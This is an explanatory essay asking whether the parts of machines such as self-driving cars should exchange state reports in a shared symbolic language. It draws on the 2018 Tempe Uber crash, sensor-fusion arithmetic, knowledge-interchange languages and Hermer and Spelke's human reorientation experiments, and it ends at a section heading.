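# Should the parts of a machine report their state in a common symbolic language?

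## What the parts of a machine can and cannot tell each other

The parts of self-driving cars, robots and other complex machines hold information in different forms. Camera software works on grids of pixels, a laser range sensor produces lists of distances, a neural network holds long rows of numbers whose meaning depends on its training, and a route planner keeps a map and a path. One part often receives another's conclusion without the reasons for it. One proposal in artificial intelligence is that each part should report its state, with reasons, in a shared symbolic language, so that other parts can check and dispute the report. A rival approach has neural networks exchange their internal numbers directly. The records of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 show in unusual detail what information can be lost between one part of a machine and the next.

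### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The system was driving at about 45 mph, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

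The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and one lidar on the roof. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. Software combined the data, tracked each object and labeled it "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or, if it was unknown, "other". To predict where the object would go, the software used a goal typical of the label (a vehicle in a lane usually follows the lane) and the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the system had already detected it. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history in its prediction.

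| Seconds before impact | Label, and sensor behind it | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle (lidar) | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle (lidar) | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other by turns (lidar) | left lane and static by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle (lidar) | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle (lidar) | along the lane to the car's left |
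| 1.5 | other (lidar) | static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle (lidar) | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

Radar detected the woman first and estimated her speed. Lidar detected her four tenths of a second later, but the software treated her as a new object with no history and no velocity. A program needs at least two positions and the time between them to calculate a velocity, and each time the software reset her history, it had only one position. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to a "vehicle" or "bicycle", although she was walking across the lane.

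The system never applied the label "pedestrian." Even that label might not have been enough, because the system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It had to rely on their observed movement to predict that they would cross, and it could do so only while their label stayed the same.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system still had a plan to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the situation had become an emergency, which ATG defined as one that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or for a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The system was designed to hold back its brakes for the first second of an emergency, to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take control, and it did not alert the operator when that second began. After the second ended, the system could brake up to its permitted limit only if that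 would prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. It was too late to prevent the collision, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and started a plan for a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better. Volvo simulated the encounter with 20 variations in the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the engineers had disabled the factory system whenever ATG's was in control, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and because the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one to brake.

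It is debatable how far this was a failure of communication. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), an MIT doctoral thesis that proposes a common symbolic language for the parts of a machine, calls failed communication between subsystems the root cause of the crash. The NTSB instead gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and listed ATG's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. But it also found that ATG had failed to manage the risk from a system that could not classify the woman or predict her path.

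The evidence also contradicts the account in which one sensor was right and another was wrong. Gilpin, quoting the NTSB's preliminary report, describes a vision system that kept changing its label while lidar detected a moving object, but the log in the final report attributes every label after the first to lidar. The recording from the driving system's forward camera shows the woman only from about two seconds before impact, by which time the label had changed repeatedly. The log shows that the system had detected her at a series of positions that traced a path across the road, and that the step that needed those positions did not use them.

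ATG made a modest repair to the prediction step, which now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes and can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. ATG then simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report on the same crash, notes that this software contained other changes as well, so the simulation cannot isolate the effect of keeping the history. The repair did not require a common language, because engineers who know which information a component is missing can send it there directly. Any advantage of a common language must therefore lie in failures that engineers did not foresee.

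### The terms, applied to the car

A *subsystem* is a part of a machine with its own task, inputs and internal format. The Uber car's lidar, its prediction step and Volvo's emergency braking are all subsystems. A subsystem's *internal state* is the information it holds at a given moment and uses to produce its next output. The prediction step's internal state included an object's label, goal and usable past positions. When the label changed, the step could no longer use any of the object's earlier positions.

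A *symbolic report* describes a subsystem's state in discrete terms with agreed meanings, such as (object 4, is moving). Discrete terms are separate items, like words, with nothing halfway between one and the next. A *common language* is a vocabulary and grammar that every subsystem can use to make and read such reports.

By that definition, the Uber car already had a limited common language, since its four labels meant the same thing to the software that assigned them and the software that predicted paths. The language was too limited. It could express "bicycle", but the prediction step got no usable record that this bicycle was the same object that had been labeled a vehicle a moment before, or why the label had changed. The crash is therefore rather weak evidence that machines need symbols. It is better evidence that symbols can cause problems when they are sent without the grounds for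 them, because the prediction step received a one-word conclusion without its grounds and then discarded grounds it already had.

Neural networks pose a harder problem than a missing record. A network usually holds what it has extracted from its input as a *distributed representation*, a pattern over many numbers that may mean nothing individually, so an engineer can't pass on "the part about movement" by copying out one number. To report in a common language, such a subsystem needs a *translator*, a procedure that turns its internal state into a symbolic report. Sensors need translators too. Gilpin built one for lidar, called a "sensor interpreter", which turns 10 to 20 seconds of readings into a description of the size and movement of nearby objects.

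### One object in three forms

Suppose that a person is pushing a bicycle across the road about 30 metres ahead of a car. To the lidar this is part of a *point cloud*. In nuScenes, a public collection of driving data that Gilpin used, each point consists of a distance to the left or right of the sensor, a distance in front or behind, a height, and the strength of the returning pulse. The sensor has 32 beams, and each beam takes 1,084 samples in a rotation. One rotation therefore yields 34,688 points, or nearly 139,000 numbers. Three of the points that bounce off the person and the bicycle might look like this (the figures are invented):

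```
(-4.0, 30.1, -0.6, 14)
(-3.2, 30.0, -0.4, 22)
(-2.1, 30.2, -1.1,  9)
```

The positions are precise, and a program could calculate from them that the object is about two metres wide. But it would first have to work out that these points belong together and that thousands of others belong to the road. The list doesn't include movement, which the program can detect only by comparing this list with the one from the next rotation.

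A neural network that detects objects converts the cloud into vectors, which are ordered rows of numbers. PointPillars, one of the networks that Gilpin reviews, learns a representation of the cloud organised by vertical columns, and a further network uses the result to detect objects. Somewhere in such a system the same person and bicycle might take this form (again invented, and with many more entries to follow):

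```
(0.31, -1.72, 0.08, 2.40, -0.55, ...)
```

No entry in the vector has to stand for "wide" or "moving". The network's later layers can use the pattern of entries because they were trained together with the layers that produce it. A separately trained network generally cannot use it without further work to connect the two. An accident investigator who printed out the whole vector would learn very little from it.

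In symbols the object becomes a handful of *triples*, statements with one slot for a thing, one for a property or relation and one for a value. These follow the lidar report in Gilpin's thesis, which goes on to test a reporting architecture on a simulation of the Tempe crash:

```
(object 4, has size, large)
(object 4, moving, true)
(object 4, has property, avoid)
```

A braking controller that has never processed a laser pulse could use a report written in a small symbolic vocabulary, but the report would leave out the detected object's size, speed and direction, and how certain the detection is. A richer vocabulary would recover some of that, with terms for heading, speed or time of first detection, but every subsystem would have to interpret each new term in the same way.

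The triple with "avoid" also differs in kind from the other two. They describe size and movement, which another sensor could confirm or contradict, while "avoid" is a recommendation. A subsystem that received only that triple would have a conclusion and nothing to test it against, much like the Uber car's prediction step. The other two triples supply part of the grounds for the recommendation, which is why the proposal calls for reasons as well as symbols.

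### Reasoning in symbols, reporting in symbols, explaining to a user

Debates about symbols in machines tend to mix up three different things, and the objections to one of them often miss the others.

A machine that reasons in symbols holds its internal state as statements and applies rules to them to reach new ones. In an example from Gilpin's thesis, the rule is that any large, moving object near the car is a threat. Given "large", "moving" and "near" as statements about object 4, the program adds "threat". Such a machine hardly needs a translator, because it can report the same statements it computes with. The common complaint about these machines is that somebody has to write the rules, and that cases arise which the rules don't cover.

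A machine can also compute in whatever form suits each task and use symbols only for reporting. The lidar software still works with points and the neural network with vectors, and the symbolic report is an extra output. A designer can want this without believing that intelligence is fundamentally symbolic, and without giving up what neural networks do well. The complaint about hand-written rules is weaker here but still applies in part, since somebody has to choose the vocabulary and build the translators. There is also a new difficulty, because the subsystem does not compute with its report. The report can be wrong about the subsystem's state without affecting its performance, so its performance would not reveal the error.

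Explanations for human users have different requirements from messages between parts. In the Tempe car, the only such explanation about the woman was the sound 0.2 seconds before impact, which signalled that the car was starting to slow down. An explanation for a user succeeds if a person understands it and can act on it, and researchers test this on people. Gilpin, for example, collected ratings of 40 explanations over 100 user trials. A vague explanation can still get high ratings, because a person who reads "there is something large in the road" looks up and fills in the rest. A path predictor cannot do that, so it needs an identifier that matches object 4 in the lidar's report to the right object in the radar's. It also needs a record of the observations behind a claim, so that it can withdraw the claim if one of them turns out to be false.

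The three are easy to confuse because one machine can do them all. Gilpin's design combines opaque vision software, reports in triples, a program that applies rules to the reports, and an English sentence for people at the end. But Gilpin argues that "the novel use of explanations is for the machine itself". The proposed common language is for reporting, and the first readers of the reports are the other subsystems. Engineers and accident investigators can read the same reports months later, whereas a prediction step in the Tempe car would have had 5.6 seconds to use them.

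## The argument for a common symbolic language, premise by premise

The case for having the parts of a machine report in shared symbols runs in five steps:

1. The parts of a machine differ in what they sense and how they process it, and each of them sometimes fails.
2. One part can catch another's fault only if it has access to the other's claim and to the grounds for that claim.
3. The private numerical outputs that parts usually exchange do not show the grounds.
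4. Statements in shared symbols can show them.
5. So the parts should report their states in shared symbols.

Steps 1 to 4 do not quite establish step 5. At most, they show that shared symbols are one way to expose faults, and a designer would still want to know whether a method that uses fewer resources exposes them just as well.

### Why it matters that the parts differ

Nobody disputes the claim in step 1 that parts fail. Its other claim, that they differ, is more important, because three copies of one program running on the same input will agree even when all three are wrong. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe an automation system that their company, MSBAI, built for aircraft simulation, space operations and similar work. They point to experience with digital control equipment in nuclear plants, where the main worry about simultaneous failures is a software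 fault shared by identical copies. The established defence is to use safeguards of different designs.

But the differences between parts also make it harder for them to communicate. A lidar program and a camera network could give each other much more new information than two copies of one neural network could, but they can't compare their vectors entry by entry as the copies could, because they have no entries in common.

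### Claims without grounds, and what grounds add

Step 2 is too strong as stated, because a part can often catch another part's fault from the claim alone. If a tracker reports a pedestrian moving at 400 km/h, no other part needs the tracker's reasons to see that the report is wrong. GURU relies heavily on this kind of check. Its rules engine compares each consequential action with hard limits and blocks it for faults such as an out-of-range value or an inconsistent unit. In an earlier test, Grosvenor and colleagues switched off one component at a time while the system generated simulation grids for 312 aircraft surfaces. Without the symbolic constraints, a measure of grid quality fell from 98 to 85 percent. It fell further without either of two of the learned components, by 23 points for one and 18 for the other. These are a company's figures for its own product, and they measure the value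 of checking claims, not the value of exchanging reasons.

When parts disagree, they need to give reasons, because a contradiction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which. *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, a talk Gilpin gave soon after the Tempe crash, describes a "reasonableness monitor", a program that compares descriptions of a scene with common-sense knowledge. The monitor rejects a description of a mailbox crossing the street, because a mailbox is an object, objects move only if something propels them, and the monitor finds nothing that could. If the description also mentions a hurricane, the monitor accepts it, because a hurricane can propel stationary objects.

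Now suppose that the two facts sit in different parts, with the high winds in a weather sensor and the mailbox in the vision software. The two outputs don't contradict each other, and nothing in either of them suggests that they are related. The link is in the monitor's reason for the rejection, which was that nothing could propel the mailbox. Had the monitor sent only the word "unreasonable", no other part could have supplied the missing fact. (Gilpin was still working on getting separate parts to combine their reasons in this way.)

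Reasons can also expose a bad objection. An earlier version of the monitor rejected the sentence "a penguin eats food", giving as its reason that a penguin lives in Antarctica and food lives in the refrigerator. This showed Gilpin that the monitor required an animal to be near its food, which was the wrong test. Unlike Gilpin, a program would have needed a rule to notice the mistake.

Gilpin also proposes that engineers correct or disable any part that gives an inadequate explanation. That seems risky. Vision software that had correctly detected a flying mailbox in the hurricane might be unable to give a good reason for it, and the policy would shut the software off during the storm.

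### Sensor fusion, a rival that needs no reasons

Engineers can already combine conflicting outputs from a machine's parts. In *sensor fusion*, a program merges the numerical outputs of several sensors into one estimate. The simplest form doesn't take into account the reasons for those outputs.

Suppose that one detector gives a probability of 0.6 that there is a pedestrian ahead and another gives 0.9. Suppose also that the prior is even, meaning that before either detector ran, a pedestrian was as likely as not. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The first detector's odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and the second's are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. With an even prior, odds of 9 mean that the detector's evidence is nine times as likely if a pedestrian is there as if the road is empty. If the two detectors make their errors independently,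 the program can multiply:

1.5 × 9 = 13.5, and 13.5 / 14.5 ≈ 0.93

This is a strong alternative to symbolic reports. The uncertain detector still contributes something, whereas a symbolic report that stated only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" would have left out its uncertainty. Nobody had to design a vocabulary of reasons, and the calculation takes almost no time.

It does need some agreement on meaning. Both numbers must refer to the same object, and the program must know what each detector assumed beforehand. If both had started from a prior of 0.1 and arrived at 0.6 and 0.9, the evidence behind those outputs would have been much stronger, and the combined odds would be 121.5, a probability of 0.99. The program cannot tell from an output of 0.9 alone which prior the detector used. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic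 AI*, similarly point out that a neural network given probabilities such as 0.7 and 0.2 as inputs can learn to combine them in a way that breaks the rules of probability, even if its output always lies between 0 and 1.

Fusion also hides conflict between detectors. If one detector gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1, the combined odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1 and the result is 0.5. Two detectors with no evidence either way would also produce 0.5, but a car should probably treat a contradiction differently from a lack of evidence.

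The worst case is a shared fault. Suppose both detectors use the same camera, and its picture froze three seconds ago. The program still multiplies 1.5 by 9 and outputs 0.93. If the frozen picture has no bearing on what is in the road now, neither detector provides any evidence, and the right answer is the even prior, 0.5. Adding detectors that use the same camera makes the error worse. Five of them at 0.9 would give odds of 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1.

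Reports that carry their provenance, the record of what a conclusion rests on, would look something like this:

```
(object 4, is a, pedestrian)  0.6  from camera 2, frame 1180
(object 4, is a, pedestrian)  0.9  from camera 2, frame 1180
```

A program that receives these can detect that the two reports share a source, so it must not multiply them as if they were independent. If new reports still cite frame 1180 a second later, it can also infer that the camera has frozen, withdraw every conclusion that depends on the camera, and keep those that came from lidar.

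A statistical model can do a good deal of this too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera is faulty 10 percent of the time. When it works, this pair of outputs occurs with probability 0.27 if a pedestrian is there and 0.02 if not, a ratio of 13.5 as before. When it is faulty, the pair occurs with probability 0.2 in either case. The odds are then

(0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.263 / 0.038 ≈ 6.9

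which is a probability of 0.87. The model has discounted the evidence for the chance of a fault without any report of reasons. If it also receives a signal that the camera has frozen, it can set the chance of a fault to 1 and return to 0.5.

| Treatment of the two outputs | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied as independent | 13.5 | 0.93 |
| Discounted for a 10 percent chance of a shared fault | 6.9 | 0.87 |
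| Camera known to be frozen | 1 | 0.50 |

Numerical methods don't have to assume independence. Marra and colleagues call that assumption a modelling choice, and note that DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic rules, can express dependence through shared causes.

The statistical model and the provenance record have different weaknesses. The statistical model works for shared causes that somebody has listed, or for failures that have happened often enough to show up in the logs. If a mechanic connects a detector to a different camera, the old correlations are out of date, while the provenance record changes with the next report. But provenance shows only that two conclusions share a source, not how strongly their errors are related, and it covers only the dependencies someone thought to record. Two networks that learned from the same photographs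 may both miss people who push bicycles, even if the networks use different cameras. A statistical model could detect that pattern from past errors even if nobody understood the cause.

Step 3 is therefore true only of numbers reported without a source. A source shows some of the grounds for a number, and a machine could get much of the protection described here from a few agreed labels for objects, sensors and times.

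### Sussman's case for accountable machines

Gerald Sussman, the MIT computer scientist who supervised Gilpin's doctoral work, helped develop a system that attaches such labels. Lemmer-Webber (2015) describes it in *A conversation with Sussman on AI and asynchronous programming*, an account reconstructed from memory. In Sussman's *propagator* model, a program consists of cells that hold partial information about a value. Each cell merges information from other cells with what it already holds, and records where the information came from. In one demonstration, which estimates the height of a building from several measurements, a cell for the fall time holds a numerical interval, from 3.0255 to 3.0322, and two symbolic labels, "shadow" and "super", for the sources that narrowed it.

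Besides labels, Sussman wanted software that could explain why it did something, what it had expected to happen, and what happened instead. He objected to AI systems that run as black boxes. If a self-driving car went off the road, he said, he could take the developer to court but would much rather take the AI. When a bystander asked how such a system could avoid being a black box, Sussman answered that a brain is also a black box while it is running, yet people can still give their reasons. In the abstract of a talk, *What, me worry?*, he argues that autonomous agents must explain their decisions in stories that other intelligent agents, including humans, can understand. He adds that the agents must be answerable in adversarial proceedings and open to correction, and that their software must be free for anyone to examine.

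The comparison with a court helps Sussman less than it first appears to. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses and check their stated reasons against other evidence, because people misremember and lie. A machine's explanation would need the same checks, since it too may differ from what caused its behaviour.

His request for expectations is easier to defend. If a part reports that object 4 will stay where it is, another part can check that against the next sensor reading without relying on the first part's reasons. In Tempe, a part that compared the Uber software's "static" predictions with the woman's successive positions would have found a clear conflict, though it would still have needed enough time to act on it.

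Accountability also mostly serves people. The project page for MIT CSAIL's *The Car Can Explain!* lists drivers, police, insurance companies, people harmed in an accident and the engineers who debug the car as those who will want an explanation. That is a good reason to keep readable records, but it doesn't establish that the braking software should depend on them.

### Whether shared symbols show the grounds

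A symbol can carry a reason from one part to another only if both parts use it for the same thing. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. During training the system may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, and nothing corrects the error, because the car should stop in both cases. This becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the learned concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

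Such a system could report that it stopped because the light was red, and that red lights require a stop. Any part that checked the reasoning would find it valid, even if the light was actually green. A second part that recognises traffic lights independently could catch the error. This favours a shared vocabulary, because two parts can contradict each other about "red light" only if both use the term. But the second part's access to the world exposes the mistake, and the stated reason contributes very little.

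Correct reasoning guarantees even less in another of their cases. A network must label three images of handwritten digits, guided only by the rule that the first two labels add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule every time by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

An explanation in terms of explicit rules is also incomplete. According to Marra and colleagues, it is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the neural network produced its symbols. A reader can trace the conclusion "stop" back to the symbol "pedestrian", but can't trace "pedestrian" back further than the translator that converted a vector into that word. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends a written specification for each point where a neural network passes symbols to other software. The specification should expose uncertainty, so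 that downstream software does not treat a doubtful prediction as fact.

Choosing the vocabulary is a different problem. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) puts formal logic at one end of a scale of ways to exchange information. Formal symbols have unambiguous meanings, but somebody often has to specify them by hand. A survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), compares programs that predict future images with programs that predict future states in symbols. Errors build up over long sequences of predicted images. Symbolic prediction is steadier, but it can work poorly when the robot observes something that fits none of the predefined symbols.

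The proposal's advantage has to lie in unforeseen failures, but designers choose the vocabulary in advance, with the situations they foresee in mind. The best answer is probably that a few general terms can describe many unforeseen events. A language with "object", "move" and "propel" can describe a mailbox in a hurricane without a special word for it, and Gilpin's later monitor used basic concepts of this kind. Only trials can settle how much such terms can describe.

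### How many translators

A common language should also save work. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each with its own format, and every part must use the output of every other. With direct translation, each part needs a translator to each of the other nine, so engineers must write 10 × 9 = 90 one-way translators. With a common language, each part needs one translator into the language and one out of it, for a total of 20. For *N* parts, the totals are *N*(*N* − 1) and 2*N*. Adding an eleventh part would require 20 more translators with direct translation, but only two more with a common language.

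In the early 1990s, Van Baalen's *Translation Between Representation Languages* used the 2*N* figure to argue for an *interlingua*, an intermediate language for exchanging knowledge between AI programs. Programs of that period stored knowledge as explicit statements in many incompatible notations. *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing* criticized some of the differences as arbitrary, such as the use of Isa, Isa-kind-of, Subsumes, AKO or Parent for what was really one relation. The numerical codes in cars also differ for every make and model, according to Gilpin, whose group had to reverse-engineer the codes for wheel speed and drive mode in its simulation of a Toyota Prius.

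In some ordinary machines, a common language doesn't reduce the number of translators. With three parts, both approaches need six translators. With two parts, the common language needs four and direct translation needs two. The figure of 90 also applies only if every part communicates with every other. In a chain of ten parts where each passes its output only to the next, nine direct translators are enough. The common language would need 18, because nine parts write it and nine read it.

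The number of translators also doesn't measure how much of each message arrives. In one of Van Baalen's tests, software translated a planning knowledge base from a language called LOOM into another called CLASSIC, through an interlingua called KIF (Knowledge Interchange Format). The first runs translated only about half of it. Many of the failures came from errors in the LOOM-to-KIF translator. After the developers repaired it, about 20 percent of the statements still could not be translated, because CLASSIC had no way to express them. A direct translator would have failed on the same statements, so the interlingua did not cause this loss, but the receiving program would still be missing a fifth of the message.

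Two programs may both use KIF and still rely on such different forms of statement that neither can process what the other sends. A further step must then find an equivalent statement in a form the receiver can use, and Van Baalen says this step is normally far harder than translating into or out of KIF. So part of the work that the common language was supposed to remove remains. Ginsberg (1991), in *Knowledge Interchange Format: The KIF of Death*, had already questioned whether a standard interlingua was practical and suggested experiments to find out.

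These programs also had an advantage over a modern car, because both ends of the translation were already symbolic. When one end is a neural network, even the first translator is hard to build, and it loses detail that the vector contained.

### Symbols for people or for parts

Much of the recent support for symbolic interfaces concerns communication with people. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that an AI system should offer a symbolic interface whatever its internal representations, but leave open whether it needs symbols for its own reasoning. Without such an interface, they argue, people would have to learn the machine's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images, video and recordings of movement. They add that using raw data alone for complicated tasks would demand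 intolerable mental effort from people.

One of their projects shows how this could work. A user asks why the system chose one plan over another. The user has already supplied a set of concepts, and a classifier for each has learned from positive and negative examples to recognise when the concept applies. The system samples the behaviour of its opaque internal model and looks for a precondition or cost, expressed in the user's concepts, that would explain the choice. It also reports how uncertain the answer is. If it can't find an explanation, it can infer that the vocabulary may lack a concept. This ability would also be valuable between the parts of a machine, because a translator that reports when no term fits is safer than one that picks the nearest word.

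But the main argument doesn't carry over to the parts, because it depends on the limits of human attention, and a route planner that reads coordinates doesn't have those limits. In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) argues that symbols are "interfaces", not intelligence, and gives the example of a busy intersection. Human drivers need a traffic light because it compresses a complicated scene into three symbols. Self-driving cars that exchange data and predict each other's paths might not need the light, though pedestrians, traffic engineers and regulators still would.

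If Sun is right, step 5 is doubtful, because parts that can exchange rich numerical data have no use for a coarser language. But the example assumes that every car has an accurate model of the intersection. The proposal is meant for machines in which one of the models is wrong, and more data does not by itself show which. Sun's better objection is that once two different situations have received the same symbol, no later reasoning can tell them apart. That is a reason to send symbols alongside numbers rather than instead of them. Neural networks might also come to share a numerical language, which would further weaken the case for symbols.

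Other proposals from 2026 do include the machine's parts among the readers. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes a store of facts, definitions and rules that every human and every AI module can consult, and that humans can correct at any time.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes the much stronger claim that a safe *world model* has to be symbolic or at least conventional software. A world model is a representation that a system uses to predict the consequences of actions. Engineers trust a pocket calculator because they have a simple theory of how it multiplies, and a modest number of tests is enough to confirm the theory. If a device instead looked up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin, passing 120 tests would show only that those 120 entries were right. Worden thinks that large neural networks are like the table, because the only complete theory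 of one is a list of its billions of connection weights. Worden therefore concludes that the world model, and the stock of shared facts that lets a machine converse with its user, must be built from something that engineers can reason about.

This argument has several problems. Worden's software would have to convert words into symbols with defined meanings, which he admits is a hard research problem, and he describes modelling the social world as unsolved. If a neural network did the conversion, the software would still get its facts from a component that has no theory behind it. Engineers can also establish more about a network than a list of its weights. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on learned world models whose *abstraction error*, the mismatch between the simplified model and what it represents, can be measured. It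 proposes building a symbolic layer on top of such models for verification. Worden himself suggests having a neural network generate proofs and ordinary software check them, which requires output in a checkable form but no symbols inside the network.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls learned numerical states indispensable for prediction and acknowledges that symbolic approaches have struggled to scale, but holds that a system needs symbols to revise the laws its predictions rest on. Its examples, Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, show that symbols have served human scientists well for this purpose, but not that machines need them for it.

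GURU, the MSBAI system, already combines symbolic records with learned vectors. Its agents share what Grosvenor and colleagues call a Common Internal Language, whose records specify types, units, physical limits, uncertainty and provenance. A record can also contain a learned vector. Agents use the vector to search for similar cases, but the rules engine never accepts it as evidence that an action is valid. The test on aircraft grids switched off the constraints but kept the language, so it is still unclear how much of the benefit depends on the shared language.

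## Does language join the separate faculties of the human mind?

GURU and the other machines described so far don't show clearly how much a shared language adds, so some designers have looked to people for evidence instead. On one view, the human mind consists partly of specialised faculties, such as one for keeping track of position and one for recognising objects, which work mostly in isolation. Psychologists call such a faculty a *module*, and they call it *encapsulated* if it draws on only a limited kind of information. If the mind works this way, something has to combine what the modules produce, and natural language is one candidate. Its vocabulary covers every subject, and its grammar lets a speaker join a word about position to a word about colour. Machine designs such as Polyscheme, whose specialised programs exchange symbols, are based on the same idea that specialised parts need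 a shared medium. Much of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which people search for keys and toys in a very small room.

### The blue wall

The experiments began in 1986, when Ken Cheng let a rat find food hidden in one corner of a rectangular box, took the rat out, disoriented it and put it back. The corners had distinctive patterns and strong smells, but the rats went by the shape of the box. Shape alone can't distinguish a corner from the one diagonally opposite. If the long wall is to the left of the short wall in one, it is also on the left in the other, while in the remaining two corners it is on the right. The rats searched the two matching corners about equally often, although they can use colours and smells in other tasks.

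Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, gave a similar task to 16 university students and 16 children aged 18 to 24 months. The room measured 4 by 6.25 feet and had white fabric walls, with an identical red panel in each corner. In one condition a blue cloth covered one of the short walls. Each student watched an experimenter hide a ring of keys behind a panel, then turned round at least ten times with eyes closed. For the toddlers, a parent hid a toy, covered the child's eyes and turned the child at least four times. These are the corners they searched first, over three trials in each condition:

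| | Correct corner | Opposite corner | Other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, white room | 26 | 21 | 1 |
| Adults, blue wall | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Toddlers, white room | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Toddlers, blue wall | 15 | 25 | 8 |

In the white room, both groups mostly chose between the two matching corners, so they had lost their bearings but remembered the room's shape. With one wall blue, the adults searched correctly 46 times out of 48, up from 26. The toddlers did no better with the blue wall, even though the experimenter had tapped on it and on the white wall opposite until they looked.

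Hermer and Spelke also asked 12 of the adults how they had chosen. All 12 mentioned the blue wall. For the white room, only one person mentioned its shape unprompted, and one more did when pressed. Many thought they had guessed at random, but their searches were not random. They had used information that they could not report. This is a milder failure than that of split-brain patients, who sometimes invent reasons for what they do.

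### Taking language away from adults

Children begin to find objects to the left or right of a coloured wall at about six. In an earlier study of 5- to 7-year-olds, Hermer-Vazquez found that children who produced phrases containing "left" and "right" were more likely to succeed. Success was not related to age, non-verbal IQ or vocabulary size. This is only a correlation, so in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) set out to test whether adults use language during the task itself.

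They had 16 students search the room with the blue wall while repeating recorded newspaper articles word by word as they heard them. The students still used the shape of the room, but chose between the blue end and the white end at chance. The same students did well once they stopped repeating speech. The speech trials always came first, so practice could have helped, though the earlier experiment with adults had shown no effect of order. A second group of 16 gave much the same result.

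Repeating speech takes effort as well as language, so another 16 students clapped along to a rhythm that changed every eight beats. Clapping made them somewhat worse at finding the correct corner, but they still found it far more often than chance. To check that clapping was not just easier than repeating speech, the researchers had 15 students look for a letter L among Ts while repeating either speech or rhythms. Repeating rhythms disrupted the search at least as much as repeating speech. But each group had only five students, so this check could have detected only a large difference.

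A better reason to suspect language is that the speech task left memory for colour intact. When the experimenters hid a sticker directly behind one of the two short walls and then carried both walls outside, 11 of 12 students picked the correct wall while repeating speech. In another version, the experimenters hid a toy in a corner at one end of a wall, and students who were repeating speech remembered which end but not which wall. They could retain either fact but not use the two together.

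### Carruthers's theory

The philosopher Peter Carruthers had suggested in *Thinking in language?* that language might be a lingua franca between partly separate systems in the mind. In 2002 he developed this suggestion into a theory, and the reorientation experiments were his main direct evidence for it.

Suppose the geometric module produces the thought that the toy is in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short one on the right, and another module produces the thought that the toy is by a blue wall. The language faculty can turn both thoughts into sentences. Because the sentences refer to the same toy and wall, and grammar allows an adjective before "wall", it can insert "blue" from one sentence into the other. On this theory, the combined thought does not exist until the language faculty has built the sentence, although the sentence need not be conscious. According to Carruthers,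 mental images could not do the same job, because vision only supplies information to the conceptual modules, whereas language also receives their conclusions.

Carruthers found some support in a study of arithmetic. Spelke and Tsivkin had taught Russian-English bilinguals new facts and calculations in one language or the other. The students retrieved exact numbers better in the language in which they had learned them, but approximate numbers equally well in both. Carruthers admitted that the reorientation experiments covered only two kinds of information. He also claimed only that human minds happen to work this way, not that every possible mind would need a natural language to combine its parts.

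Several replies appeared with Carruthers's article. *The spatial reorientation data do not support the thesis...* (2002) holds that the experiments give no reason to accept his theory. *Language's role in enabling abstract, logical thought* (2002) objects that people sometimes integrate information from different modules without language, and sometimes fail to do so even when they can put the information into words. *Internalizing communication* (2003) suggests that words may be conventional signals that help people think but are not what thoughts are made of. Another objection was that language receives input from too many modules to be a module itself. Carruthers answers in *Author's Response* that a system is a module if it consults only limited information while processing, however many sources supply its inputs. His answer seems right, and it also fits a machine's route planner reasonably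 well.

### Larger rooms, other animals and weaker replications

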